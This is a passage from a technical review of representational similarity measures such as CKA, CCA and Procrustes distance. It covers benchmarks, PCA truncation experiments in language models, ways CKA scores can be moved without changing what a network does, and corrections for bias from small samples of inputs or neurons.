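| Seed, image classifiers | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.06 | 0.06 | – |

PWCCA has no values for the image classifiers because their layers had more neurons than there were inputs.

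Ding and colleagues tested ten BERT models at 14 levels of deletion, from no components to 767 of the 768. Within one model, deleting more components increases the distance on every measure. The measures therefore differ mainly in how they rank a truncated copy of the reference layer against an intact layer from another seed. Under CKA, the truncated copy tends to be closer to the reference even when its probe accuracy is much lower.

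The HANS test measures out-of-distribution accuracy, meaning accuracy on inputs that differ systematically from the training data. Other researchers had fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT model 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the seed. The 100 models did about equally well on ordinary test sentences. HANS contains pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it. The models' accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%.

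Ding and colleagues calculated the distances from activations on ordinary sentences, yet the distances correlated with the gaps in HANS accuracy. Seeds can therefore produce differences that matter, and a measure that ignored every effect of the seed would fail this test. The results for individual layers show where the measures diverge:

| Layer | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
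| 7 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 9 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 12 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

In the middle of the network, the choice of measure makes no difference. In every layer from 9 to 12, the correlation is lowest for CKA and rises through Procrustes distance and PWCCA to the plain mean of CCA, so measures that favour high-variance directions less do better. This suggests that in the later layers, the differences related to HANS accuracy lie partly in small components. The evidence is only a correlation, because the study did not delete those components and measure HANS accuracy again.

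All the measures failed when the pretraining seed varied too, and when image classifiers trained from different seeds processed corrupted images. Across 19 kinds of corruption, the correlation for Procrustes distance ranged from −0.23 for altered contrast to 0.17 for shot noise. Ding and colleagues suggest this may be because out-of-distribution accuracy varied less in these tests than on HANS, or because it may be harder to account for pretraining and fine-tuning differences at the same time.

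They recommended Procrustes distance as the most consistent measure. It scored highest only on the antonym and corrupted-image tests, where no measure did well, but its score was never far below the best on the others. Its average over the language tests was 0.58, compared with 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA.

### The ReSi benchmark

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, extended this approach to 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. A graph here is a set of linked items, such as papers that cite each other. Their benchmark consists of six tests:

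- Do distances between networks with different seeds correlate with differences in accuracy?
- Do they correlate with differences in individual predictions?
- Does the measure separate networks that learned correct labels from networks that learned random ones?
- Does it separate networks according to how far they could rely on a shortcut, an artificial feature that gives away the label?
- Does it separate networks according to how much the researchers altered the training inputs, a technique called augmentation?
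- Within a network, do layers score as less similar the further apart they are?

No measure was best for every type of network. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image classifiers and 11th for graph networks. Procrustes distance ranked in the top half for all three. Jaccard similarity, a little-used measure that compares each input's nearest neighbours in the two networks, was the best overall for images.

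Results for two of the networks show how much the rankings vary. The rows on accuracy, predictions and layer order give rank correlations. The other two rows give the area under a precision–recall curve, which is 1 if the measure separates the groups perfectly.

| Network and test | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA | SVCCA | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, accuracy differences | −0.06 | −0.14 | −0.33 | −0.08 | 0.17 |
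| BERT, prediction differences | 0.48 | 0.40 | −0.32 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| BERT, shortcuts | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18, accuracy differences | 0.36 | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0.29 | −0.11 |
| ResNet18, prediction differences | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| ResNet18, random labels | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ResNet18, shortcuts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| ResNet18, layer order | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.55 |

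For BERT, CKA did not correlate with differences in accuracy but clearly correlated with differences in predictions. Two networks can have the same accuracy, each misclassifying 10% of film reviews, but make their mistakes on different reviews. Comparing individual predictions is therefore a better test of similarity measures, and the accuracy gaps that Ding and colleagues used may have understated how well the measures track behaviour.

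The small number of inputs probably explains why PWCCA's values for BERT are negative, despite its strong results in the earlier benchmark. The validation set of film reviews has only 872 sentences, so if both layers have full rank, at least 665 of the 768 canonical correlations equal 1, whatever the networks have learned.

Small choices in preparing the data also affect the results. The benchmark includes two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they first scale both layers to the same overall size. When used to separate BERT models by how many random labels they had learned, the version with scaling scored 0.49 and the version without it scored 0.86.

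ReSi compares only the last hidden layer, except in the test of layer order. Klabunde and colleagues checked that the networks behaved as intended, for example that they used the shortcut, but they acknowledge that networks with identical behaviour can still work differently inside.

### Truncation inside language models

The benchmarks measure probes on truncated layers or the behaviour of intact networks. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 instead truncate activations inside a language model and run the remaining layers on the result.

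In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) projected the 768-dimensional activations in blocks 3 to 8 of GPT-2 onto their top principal components and measured the model's perplexity, the exponential of its average loss. A perplexity of 47 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 47 equally likely tokens.

| Components kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
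|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 | 100% | 47 |

Keeping only the components that explain 99% of the variance, the usual SVCCA threshold, made perplexity 11 times as high. Removing just the last 0.1% of the variance tripled perplexity.

The figures come from a small experiment by a single author at a compression company, using 16 held-out text samples. The projection affected six blocks, so errors could build up from one to the next, and the later layers had never processed truncated activations in training. The experiment also had no control that replaced truncation with random changes of the same size.

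Salfati's explanation does not fit the data. Salfati defines a direction's importance as its variance multiplied by the model's sensitivity to changes in that direction, and reports that sensitivity was roughly equal for all 768 directions. By that definition, importance would be as concentrated in the top components as variance is, and truncation would do little harm. The sensitivity test used small amounts of noise, and its results may not apply to removing a component.

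Salfati also compared two sets of 128 directions in Mistral 7B, a 2023 model with 4,096 dimensions. One set contained the top principal components in the middle of the network, and the other contained the directions that best predicted the final block's output according to CCA. The sets overlapped by only 4%. If overlap means the average squared length of one set's directions after projection onto the other, two random sets of this size would overlap by 128/4,096, or about 3%. On this measure, choosing directions by variance was hardly better than choosing them at random for finding the predictive ones.

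*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) shows why controls matter. It truncated activations in Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B to 25% or 50% of their dimensions, tested the models on three sets of multiple-choice questions, and compared the results with those from random projections and random noise. By the study's criterion for behaviour, truncation could be distinguished from all the controls in only 2 of 12 combinations of model, question set and share of dimensions kept. With 200 questions per combination, small differences in accuracy would be hard to detect.

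Deleting the largest components can change specific aspects of a model's output. In a case study, *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) removed individual principal components at the 12th layer of a language model. Without the first component, the model dropped its usual response format and gave the answer directly, which suggests that this component mainly affected style. The second and third seemed to help the model draw a conclusion from its reasoning, and those ranked between the third and tenth had little effect. The evidence consists of example outputs, so it does not show how often these effects occur.

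### Weighting directions by their effect on the output

If variance is a poor guide to importance, compression methods can measure importance more directly. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Beyond Variance*, choose the directions to keep by using the gradient of the loss. Let x be a layer's activation vector for one token, g the gradient of the loss with respect to x, and P a projection onto k directions. Their method looks for the P that minimises the average of

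(gᵀ(x − Px))²

The expression in brackets approximates the change in the loss when the projection removes x − Px. Suppose X = [10a, s] and the loss depends only on s. The gradient along a is then zero, so removing a does not change the loss, and the method keeps s. Ordinary truncation to one component would keep a instead.

Shihab and colleagues halved the rank of Mistral-7B's activations with both methods:

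| Test | Original model | Directions chosen by variance | Directions chosen with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 62.3% | 51.5% | 57.8% |
| Completing factual statements (LAMA) | 54.1% | 42.8% | 50.4% |
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 84.5% | 82.3% | 83.1% |
| Perplexity (WikiText-2) | 5.24 | 6.12 | 5.65 |

The gradient method did better on every test, though the results were similar when the researchers kept 80% of the rank. Shihab and colleagues conclude that truncation by variance preserves grammar but discards facts, because facts lie in low-variance directions.

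The scores support this only in part. MMLU questions have four options and BLiMP questions have two, so guessing gives 25% and 50%. Truncation by variance removed 29% of the model's margin over guessing on MMLU and 6% on BLiMP. The gradient method removed 12% and 4%. Both methods damaged knowledge more than grammar, which suggests that knowledge is more fragile whichever directions are removed. The study did not test random truncation, which would show how much of the damage comes from choosing directions by variance.

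*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) included such a comparison. The unembedding is the matrix that converts a language model's final hidden state into a logit, or pre-softmax score, for every token in the vocabulary. The singular values here are those of the unembedding's weights, so a small one means that moving the hidden state in the corresponding direction barely changes the logits, however much the activations vary along it.

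For each text, Xu took the state's component in the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values and replaced it with the average over other texts. This removed what distinguished the text in those directions. As a control, Xu also made random changes of the same length. In ten models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, the replacement moved the logits less than the random changes did, but on average it changed the predicted probabilities and the loss several times as much.

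The reason lies in which tokens each quantity counts. Let δₜ be the change in token t's logit, pₜ its probability and V the number of tokens. If the logits are centred, then

squared logit distance = (1/V) Σ (δₜ − δₛ)²

prediction change ≈ ½ Σ pₜ pₛ (δₜ − δₛ)²

where both sums run over all pairs of tokens t and s. The first counts every pair equally, and almost all pairs consist of implausible tokens. The second counts mainly the few plausible ones. Suppose a model gives "cup" and "glass" a probability of one half each. Raising one logit by ε and lowering the other by ε gives a squared logit distance of 2ε² and a prediction change of ε²/2. The same change to two very unlikely tokens also gives a distance of 2ε², but hardly affects the prediction. Xu found that the differences between the two leading candidates lay disproportionately in the directions with the smallest singular values.

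The effect varies across texts. The 10% of texts with the largest excess loss accounted for most of the total excess loss, and predictions changed more than they did under the random changes in only 47% to 68% of texts, depending on the model.

Xu then reduced the unembedding's rank by 5%, 10% and 20%. Removing the directions with the smallest singular values raised the loss more than random truncation in every model. Removing the singular directions with the smallest expected effect on the prediction raised it less than random truncation in all ten models at 10% and 20%, and in most at 5%. A third method, adapted from a compression technique called SVD-LLM, raised the loss even less in most models. It accounts for both how strongly the unembedding amplifies a direction and how much the hidden states vary along it. Activation variance was therefore useful in combination with the weights.

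Xu argues that linear CKA could likewise be high for two sets of hidden states that lead to different predictions, but does not calculate it. The experiments cover only the final hidden state, where no later layer can compensate for a change.

### What probes and accuracy figures measure

A linear probe can recover a property from a layer even if the network does not use that property. The result also depends on the kind of probe. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) found that keeping only the first 64 principal components hardly changed how well a probe performed. Its main comparison used a difference-of-means probe, which scores each input along the line between the two classes' average activations. Unlike a logistic classifier, this probe does not learn to give less weight to noisy, high-variance directions, so a weak signal may contribute little to its score even before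 truncation. The result is therefore evidence that the large components carried enough information to detect this property, but only weak evidence about what the small ones contained.

Klabunde and colleagues explain in their survey that if two networks behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. But different representations can also produce the same output. A behavioural test can therefore show that a similarity score does not reflect an important difference, but not that a low score is wrong, since the networks may differ on an untested task.

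Averages can also hide damage to individual inputs. In *Geometric Structure Predicts Per-Example Neighborhood Loss Under PCA Truncation*, Loganathan, Anand and Arivazhagan (2026) reduced text embeddings, vectors that represent whole sentences, to their top principal components. With the 384-dimensional encoder MiniLM, sentences kept on average only about half of their ten nearest neighbours when 64 components were retained. Yet truncation changed at most about 7% of a probe's judgements of whether a sentence was positive. Sentences kept more of their neighbours when the retained components contained a larger share of their embedding's squared length.

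Deleting components did more harm to a search task that depends on neighbours. On SciFact, a collection of scientific claims and abstracts, Loganathan and colleagues scored the encoder from 0 to 1 on how well it ranked the relevant abstracts. The score fell by 0.03 with 128 components kept, 0.11 with 64 and 0.19 with 32. A researcher who had tested only the sentiment probe would have concluded that most of these components were dispensable.

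## Changes that move a score without changing what the network does

Deleting components can remove information that a network needs. Researchers have also tested the opposite case by altering activations in ways that later layers can ignore and checking whether the similarity score changes. A score can fail by being low for layers that support the same outputs or high for layers that support different ones. The two-signal examples proved that both failures are mathematically possible, and both also occur in trained networks, sometimes without a researcher altering anything.

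### Moving some of the inputs

Suppose the layer that processed the four photographs gains a third neuron, E, which outputs a large number c for some photographs and 0 for the others. If the next layer gives E a weight of zero, the network's output stays the same whatever c is. The new layer, Y = [A, B, E], still contains everything in X = [A, B], but its CKA with X can fall well below 1.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out the general case. Take a centred activation matrix X with n rows, leave a share ρ of the rows in place, and move all the others by a distance c in one direction. As c grows without limit,

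CKA → ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖²/L² · √PR, with PR = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ²

The vector m is the average of the rows that stayed in place, and L² is the average squared length of all the rows in X. The participation ratio, PR, measures the effective number of dimensions. It equals p if p components have the same variance, and is close to 1 if a single component has almost all the variance.

The component formula for CKA gives a short proof. When c is large, almost all the variance of the moved layer lies in one component, w, which has one value for the rows that stayed and another for the rows that moved. CKA then reduces to

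CKA → Σᵢ λᵢ⟨uᵢ, w⟩² / √Σᵢλᵢ² = ‖Xᵀw‖²/‖XᵀX‖

Since w has a mean of zero and a length of one, its two values must be −√((1 − ρ)/(nρ)) and √(ρ/(n(1 − ρ))). Inserting them gives ‖Xᵀw‖² = nρ‖m‖²/(1 − ρ), and dividing by ‖XᵀX‖ gives the result. The direction of the move drops out. What matters is how strongly X already separates the two groups, as the limits for the photographs show:

| Photographs that E responds to | CKA of X and Y | Procrustes similarity |
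|---|---|---|
| Car and truck | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Truck | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Dog and truck | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Dog and car | 0 | 0 |

CKA stays high in the top row because the contrast between animals and vehicles is already the largest component of X. Mean CCA and the regression score for predicting X from Y are 1 in every row, since Y still contains A and B.

Davari and colleagues draw two corollaries. First, if only one of n inputs moves, and it starts at a typical distance from the origin, the limit is about √PR/n, where PR is the participation ratio. With 10,000 images and a PR of 16, the limit is about 0.0004, so a single outlier can bring CKA close to zero. Second, if a flat boundary separates the two groups and one group moves parallel to it, the same linear classifier separates them with the same margin, however far the group moves.

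They expect the limit to be small in practice, partly because weight decay, a penalty on large weights, keeps activations small. But shrinking all activations together does not change the limit, because the formula contains only the ratio of two squared lengths.

The theorem also leaves open how far the inputs have to move. If the two groups are unrelated to the components of X, and the move is in a direction that X does not use,

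CKA = 1/√(1 + t²), with t = c²ρ(1 − ρ)√PR/L²

With a participation ratio of 16, moving the activations of half the images by 1.3 times the typical length L is enough to halve CKA. Halving it by moving the activations of a single image out of 10,000 would take a distance of 66L.

Davari and colleagues first drew 10,000 points from each of two neighbouring unit cubes with 1,000 dimensions and moved one cube's points away in a random direction. CKA with the original points soon fell below 0.2, and their formula gives a limit of 0.11. They then moved one class's activations in the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier, without crossing the boundaries that a linear classifier had found. CKA with the original activations fell to nearly zero, although a single linear classifier still labelled both versions with more than 90% accuracy. Moving the activations of a single image also lowered CKA,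 but only over much larger distances.

As in the two-signal examples, CKA measures the geometry correctly here, but the low score does not mean that a classifier can no longer use the layer in the same way.

### Noise that the output ignores

High-variance noise can have the same effect without singling out any inputs. Qian and Pehlevan (2025) came across this problem in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, while training recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and feed their activity back in each time. They wanted a second network to solve a task differently from a reference network, so they added a term to the second network's training loss that penalized similarity between the two. With CKA as the similarity measure, the second network could have lowered the penalty by adding high-variance noise to its activity while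 still using the reference solution.

To derive how low CKA can go, suppose the reference activations X vary in only k dimensions across n inputs. The second network has the activations Y = [X, σZ], where Z contains d neurons of independent Gaussian noise that the output ignores. When σ is large, the noise dominates the formula:

CKA → ‖ZᵀX‖²/(‖XᵀX‖ ‖ZᵀZ‖)

If there are many noise neurons, the noise patterns for any two inputs are almost uncorrelated, so ZZᵀ is close to d times the identity matrix. It follows that ‖ZᵀX‖² = tr(XᵀZZᵀX) ≈ d‖X‖² and ‖ZᵀZ‖ = ‖ZZᵀ‖ ≈ d√n. Therefore

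CKA → ‖X‖²/(√n ‖XᵀX‖) = √(PR/n) ≤ √(k/n)

The last step holds because the participation ratio cannot exceed the number of dimensions. In two of the study's three tasks, a training batch had 3,200 rows (32 trials of 100 time steps each). A three-dimensional solution could therefore have a CKA of at most about 0.03 with its own noisy copy. If there are fewer noise neurons than inputs, as there would be in the study's 128-neuron networks, ‖ZZᵀ‖ is larger than the approximation assumes and the limit is lower.

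Predicting Y from X by regression explains only about k/n of the variance, while predicting X from Y is perfect. Qian and Pehlevan therefore penalised how well the new network's activity predicted the reference network's, because the noise does not lower that score. They note that CCA would also have worked.

The noise construction is a theoretical proof, and the choice of penalty kept the trained networks from using it. The networks trained with that penalty found really different solutions. In one task, a network had to remember an angle and report it later. Ordinary networks held the angle in a steady pattern of activity, whereas one of the penalised networks held it in a rotating pattern. That network did better than the ordinary ones on the hardest trials, with heavy noise and a long memory period, but worse when the memory period was short. A low similarity score may therefore be correct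 for two networks that can both do a task.

### High scores between layers that differ

Inputs with very large activations can also raise CKA. If two layers each have a neuron that responds very strongly to the same inputs, such as images of a truck, the same component dominates both layers' representations, and CKA approaches 1 regardless of how their other neurons respond.

Davari and colleagues showed that training can raise or lower CKA. They took a trained CIFAR-10 classifier and trained it further on the sum of two losses. One loss kept the network's outputs close to the original ones. The other pushed its CKA map, the table of CKA scores between every pair of layers, toward a chosen target. They adjusted the balance between the losses during training to protect accuracy.

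| Network and kernel | Original accuracy | First and last layers made similar | All layers made similar | All layers made dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, linear CKA | 85.9% | 85.4% | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| Convolutional, RBF CKA (σ = 0.8 × median distance) | 85.9% | 85.5% | 85.4% | 84.3% |
| Vision Transformer | 88.7% | 88.3% | 88.5% | 85.2% |

They also produced maps that resembled a Christmas tree and a goblin, with accuracy no lower than 85.3%. Average accuracy on corrupted images stayed between 65.5% and 66.0%, compared with 66.0% for the original network. In a plot of the last hidden layer of the network whose layers had all become similar, a group of images from one class had moved far from the rest. No term in the loss specified this shift, so the mechanism in the theorem had emerged from training.

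The experiment shows that networks can have many different CKA maps and almost the same accuracy. These networks may compute their answers in different ways, because the extra training could change every layer.

Davari and colleagues also found fairly high CKA scores without steering them, when they compared the early layers of a network trained on correct labels with those of one that had memorised random labels and those of an untrained one. Linear probes indicated that these layers were not equally useful for classifying images. The probes are better evidence of a difference than the researchers' observation that the filters looked very different, because filters that look different can still span the same space.

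Cloos and colleagues produced synthetic data that reached a CKA close to 1 without fully encoding the monkeys' task. They also looked for the score at which a decoder could extract from the synthetic data about 90% of the task information in a brain recording. For one recording, this score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across six measures. It also varied between recordings. Angular Procrustes similarity had to exceed roughly 0.5 for one and 0.8 for another. A fixed rule such as "above 0.9 means similar" therefore has no general justification.

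Cloos and colleagues optimised two scores at once and found that a high angular Procrustes score implied a high score for unregularised regression, but not the reverse. CKA was mostly independent of a common version of RSA that compares uncentred Euclidean distance tables using cosine similarity, so data could score high on one and low on the other.

### Block structure in large image classifiers

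Dominant inputs also arise in ordinary training. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) trained residual networks of different widths and depths and computed the CKA map of each. In wide or deep networks, a long run of consecutive layers had very high scores with each other, forming a bright square on the map that they called the block structure. Smaller networks also developed the block structure when trained on less data, so it depends on a network's size relative to its data.

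Inside the block, the first principal component explained most of the variance and was nearly the same in every layer. As its share of the variance approaches 1, CKA between two layers approaches ⟨u₁, w₁⟩², the squared cosine between their first components. Removing the first component before computing CKA almost erased the block.

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the component to a small group of images whose values on it were orders of magnitude above the median. These images had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another with the same architecture but a different seed. Plain images in the matching colour activated the layers even more strongly than the photographs did. Leaving the most dominant 10% of images out of the comparison removed the block in all three training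 runs they examined, and in one run leaving out 1% was enough.

The networks trained from the two seeds both classify CIFAR-10 well, but their layers inside the block have low CKA with each other because different images dominate them. This complicates the earlier finding by Kornblith and colleagues that CKA between seeds approached 1 as networks became wider. Extra width can make networks more similar until one component dominates the activations, after which the score depends on which images contribute most to that component.

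The high scores within one network are less clearly wrong. Nguyen and colleagues found that they could delete some of the layers in the block with little loss of accuracy, so those layers may have been doing little. But a high score in the block mainly reflects the shared first component, and would hardly change if the layers differed in their smaller components.

The dominant component does not seem to be necessary for good performance. Nguyen and colleagues penalised the first component during training whenever it explained more than 20% of a layer's variance. This removed the block structure and made networks with different seeds more similar. Accuracy hardly changed in a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 (94.3% to 94.4%) and rose from 74.1% to 75.1% in a 218-layer network on CIFAR-100. Randomly altering the colours of training images also weakened the block structure. The researchers warn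 that such changes to training may affect accuracy in other ways, so the gains do not prove that block structure is harmful. They used large networks and small datasets, and did not test language models.

### Very large activations in language models

The first token of a text can cause a similar problem in language models. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of related words by averaging each word's token activations and taking the cosine between the two averages. In Qwen2 and Phi-3, which read text from left to right, the cosine was close to 1.000 for essentially any pair, including random ones, because a single token near the start had an activation so large that it dominated the average whatever the word was. The researchers fixed this by leaving out the first position. They link the problem to two effects known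 from other models: a few huge activations at fixed positions, and initial tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their content.

This was a cosine between two words, not a CKA score, but the same algebra shows what could happen to CKA. Suppose a researcher compares two unrelated layers using one row per token. In both layers, first tokens make up 1% of the rows and lie ten times the typical length away from the others, in a direction of their own. If both layers also have a participation ratio of 16 without this offset, t is 3.96 and

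CKA = t²/(1 + t²) = 0.94

The score would reflect only that both layers mark the beginning of a text. Averaging the activations over each text's tokens first would help, because centring removes anything that is the same for every text. But in a text of T tokens, the average contains 1/T of the first token's activation, so texts of different lengths would still differ along the direction of that activation.

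A few directions can also dominate a layer's variance even when no single token is responsible. In Salfati's experiment on GPT-2, eight components held about 95% of the variance. CKA between such a layer and its eight-component version must therefore be at least about 0.98, even though truncating to those components ruined the model's predictions.

### Possible remedies

Davari and colleagues say they do not mean to cast doubt on CKA in general, since some of the transformations they studied may not occur in many applications. They see the greatest risk where researchers do not know how a model was trained, as with pretrained models downloaded from the internet. CKA's success in the layer-identification test also shows that such distortions do not necessarily make every comparison unreliable. The block structure and the first-token effect are stronger reasons for concern than the steering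 experiments, because they arose without anyone trying to change a score.

The simplest check is to recompute the score without the inputs that have the largest activations or the largest values on the first component. If the score changes a lot, those inputs largely determined the original. The new score is not necessarily better, because leaving out inputs can hide something the network has learned about its data, such as a strong response to blue backgrounds. For language models, excluding the first token is easier to justify when its activation hardly depends on the text. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compares 14 language models, avoids most of the problem by computing CKA only at the last token of the input.

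Other kernels help only partly. A cosine kernel divides each dot product by the lengths of the two activation vectors. This stops one distant image from dominating the table, but a large group of images whose vectors point in the same direction still can. Nguyen and colleagues found weaker blocks with cosine and RBF kernels than with the linear one, and leaving out the dominant images removed the blocks for every kernel they tried. In the experiment with two cubes, RBF CKA also fell below 0.2 when σ was the median distance or half of it. The score did not change when σ was a fifth of the median, but Davari and colleagues consider that setting much less informative.

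Davari and colleagues recommend reporting several measures, including Procrustes distance. This works best if the measures weight directions differently. In the photograph example, Procrustes similarity falls along with CKA, although less steeply, so a reader could mistake their agreement for confirmation. Regressing X on Y and Y on X is more useful. If CKA is low but Y predicts X almost perfectly, Y contains nearly everything in X along with something larger. If CKA is high but mean CCA is low, the layers probably share a few large components and little else. Both interpretations require many more inputs than neurons, to keep chance correlations small.

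## How few inputs or neurons distort the scores

Researchers compute similarity scores from a finite set of inputs, but they usually want to know how similar two networks are on all inputs of some kind, such as all natural photographs. A score from 1,000 photographs is only an estimate of that value. Its average squared error is the sum of two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the difference between the true value and the average estimate over many samples. Variance measures how much the estimate changes from one sample to the next. Neuroscientists have a second source of error, because their electrodes record from only a small fraction of the neurons in a brain region.

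### What CKA gives two unrelated layers

CCA finds correlations by chance when there are few inputs per neuron, and CKA has a similar problem. Suppose X and Y each contain p neurons of independent Gaussian noise with variance 1, for n inputs. The layers have nothing in common, so CKA should be 0.

After centring, the dot product of a neuron in X with a neuron in Y has an average square of n − 1. There are p² such pairs, so ‖YᵀX‖² is (n − 1)p² on average. The same reasoning gives an average of p(n − 1)(n + p) for ‖XᵀX‖² and ‖YᵀY‖². Dividing the first result by the second gives

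CKA ≈ p/(n + p)

With 512 neurons and 1,024 inputs, two unrelated layers therefore have a CKA of about 1/3.

This comes from the diagonal entries of the Gram matrices. CKA multiplies the corresponding entries of the two matrices and adds up the products to get its numerator. For two different inputs, the product is about as likely to be negative as positive, so these products nearly cancel. But each diagonal entry pairs an input with itself, which gives a squared length. Squared lengths are always positive, so the products of the diagonal entries add up and account for almost the whole numerator.

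Real layers spread their variance unevenly across directions. If both layers have the same participation ratio PR, or effective number of dimensions, the same calculation then gives approximately PR/(n + PR).

| Inputs | Chance CKA, 768 equal components | Chance CKA, participation ratio of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.002 |

A few dominant components thus protect CKA from chance similarity, but not CCA, whose chance level depends on the full width.

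Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, simulated unrelated layers with 128 to 2,048 neurons and 128 to 4,096 inputs. Uncorrected similarity scores rose with the ratio of neurons to inputs for both Gaussian and heavy-tailed noise. The researchers also proved that the scores remain inflated when the layers share a real signal, so a wider network can appear more similar to another even if the shared signal is no stronger.

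### Leaving out an input's comparison with itself

Song and colleagues derived a corrected estimator of HSIC, the unnormalised quantity behind CKA, in 2012. Let K̃ and L̃ be the Gram matrices of the two layers with their diagonals set to zero, and let 1 be a column of ones. The corrected estimate is

HSIC = [tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(1ᵀK̃L̃1)/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

The first term compares the two layers on the same pairs of inputs, and the other two handle the centring. Together, the three terms average only over products of distinct inputs, so no input is compared with itself. The estimate is unbiased if all of the layer's neurons are known.

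Replacing all three HSIC values in CKA with corrected ones removes most of the chance similarity, and the result can be negative. In the photograph example, neuron C (animals or vehicles) and neuron D (small or large) are exactly uncorrelated. If each neuron is treated as a separate layer, plain CKA is 0, but corrected CKA is −0.5. With only four inputs, unrelated neurons have an average squared correlation of 1/3, so a correlation of exactly zero is less than expected by chance. A slightly negative value therefore doesn't indicate an error.

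This version uses unbiased estimates of HSIC, but a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally biased, so the common name "unbiased CKA" is not quite accurate.

### When the neurons are also a sample

Sampling neurons has the opposite effect and makes CKA too low. The quantity ‖XᵀX‖² in its denominator is the sum of the squared dot products between all pairs of neurons in X, including each neuron with itself. These self-pairs make up one in 100 pairs in a sample of 100 neurons, but a negligible share in the whole population. In a sample, they inflate the denominator, which contains the HSIC of X with itself and of Y with itself. They don't inflate the numerator, the HSIC between X and Y, because it never pairs a neuron with itself.

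Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, give an approximate formula for neurons with Gaussian responses to a fixed set of inputs:

plain CKA ≈ true CKA / √((1 + PR₁/p₁)(1 + PR₂/p₂))

Here PR₁ and PR₂ are the participation ratios of the full populations, and p₁ and p₂ are the numbers of recorded neurons. If both populations have a participation ratio of 50, recording 200 neurons from each lowers CKA to 80% of its true value, and recording 50 from each lowers it to half.

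Whether the CKA of 1/3 between the unrelated layers is too high or too low depends on what is being sampled. It is too high if the inputs are the sample. Suppose instead that the 1,024 inputs are fixed and the 512 neurons in each layer are drawn at random from that layer's own infinite population of noise neurons. Within each population, all inputs are equally far apart, so the two population Gram matrices are identical and the true CKA is 1, which makes the score of 1/3 too low.

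Chun and colleagues (2025) correct the terms that compare a population with itself. They apply the estimator of Song and colleagues to every pair of different neurons and average the results:

HSIC(X, X) = Σ HSIC(xₐxₐᵀ, x_b x_bᵀ) / (p(p − 1)), summed over a ≠ b

where xₐ lists the responses of neuron a. This makes sense for brain recordings. For an artificial network, a researcher can usually record the whole layer, so correcting for sampled inputs is enough unless the question concerns a hypothetical wider network.

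### Which components a small recording loses

Kang and colleagues examined the effect of sampling neurons on individual components, which a single correction factor does not show. They hold the inputs fixed and model a recording as a random projection of the full population onto fewer neurons. The recorded components are then mixtures of the true ones. If Qᵢⱼ is the average squared overlap between recorded component i and true component j, and M̃ⱼₐ is the squared overlap between true component j and component a of a fully known model, then the overlap that a researcher can expect to observe is

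Mᵢₐ = Σⱼ Qᵢⱼ M̃ⱼₐ

With many neurons, Q is close to the identity matrix and the observed overlaps are correct. With few neurons, each recorded component spreads over many true ones, which lowers both CKA and the version of CCA that Kang and colleagues compute from the top ten components.

The loss is abrupt in a simple model where one component has variance ℓ and all the others have variance 1. By a standard result in random matrix theory, the recording contains a recognisable version of the strong component only if

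ℓ > 1 + √(n/p)

For 1,000 inputs, the threshold is 4.2 with 100 neurons and 2 with 1,000 neurons. A component with a variance of 3 is therefore lost with 100 neurons. With 1,000, its recorded version has an average squared overlap of 0.5 with the original. For a component with a variance of 10, this overlap is about 0.42 with 100 neurons and 0.89 with 1,000.

Limited recordings favour high-variance components whichever similarity measure is applied later, so even CCA can miss a small signal that a model and a brain region share.

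Kang and colleagues tested the theory on an image classifier, ResNet18, where the full layer is available for comparison. The predicted overlaps for the leading components matched the measured ones, and the CKA between the full layer and the sampled one fell as they sampled fewer neurons. They also propose a way to estimate the true similarity from a recording:

1. Assume that the true variances follow a power law, i^(−1−δ), and find the δ that best explains the recorded variances.
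2. Use these variances to calculate Q.
3. Find the overlaps M̃ between 0 and 1 for which QM̃ is closest to the observed M.

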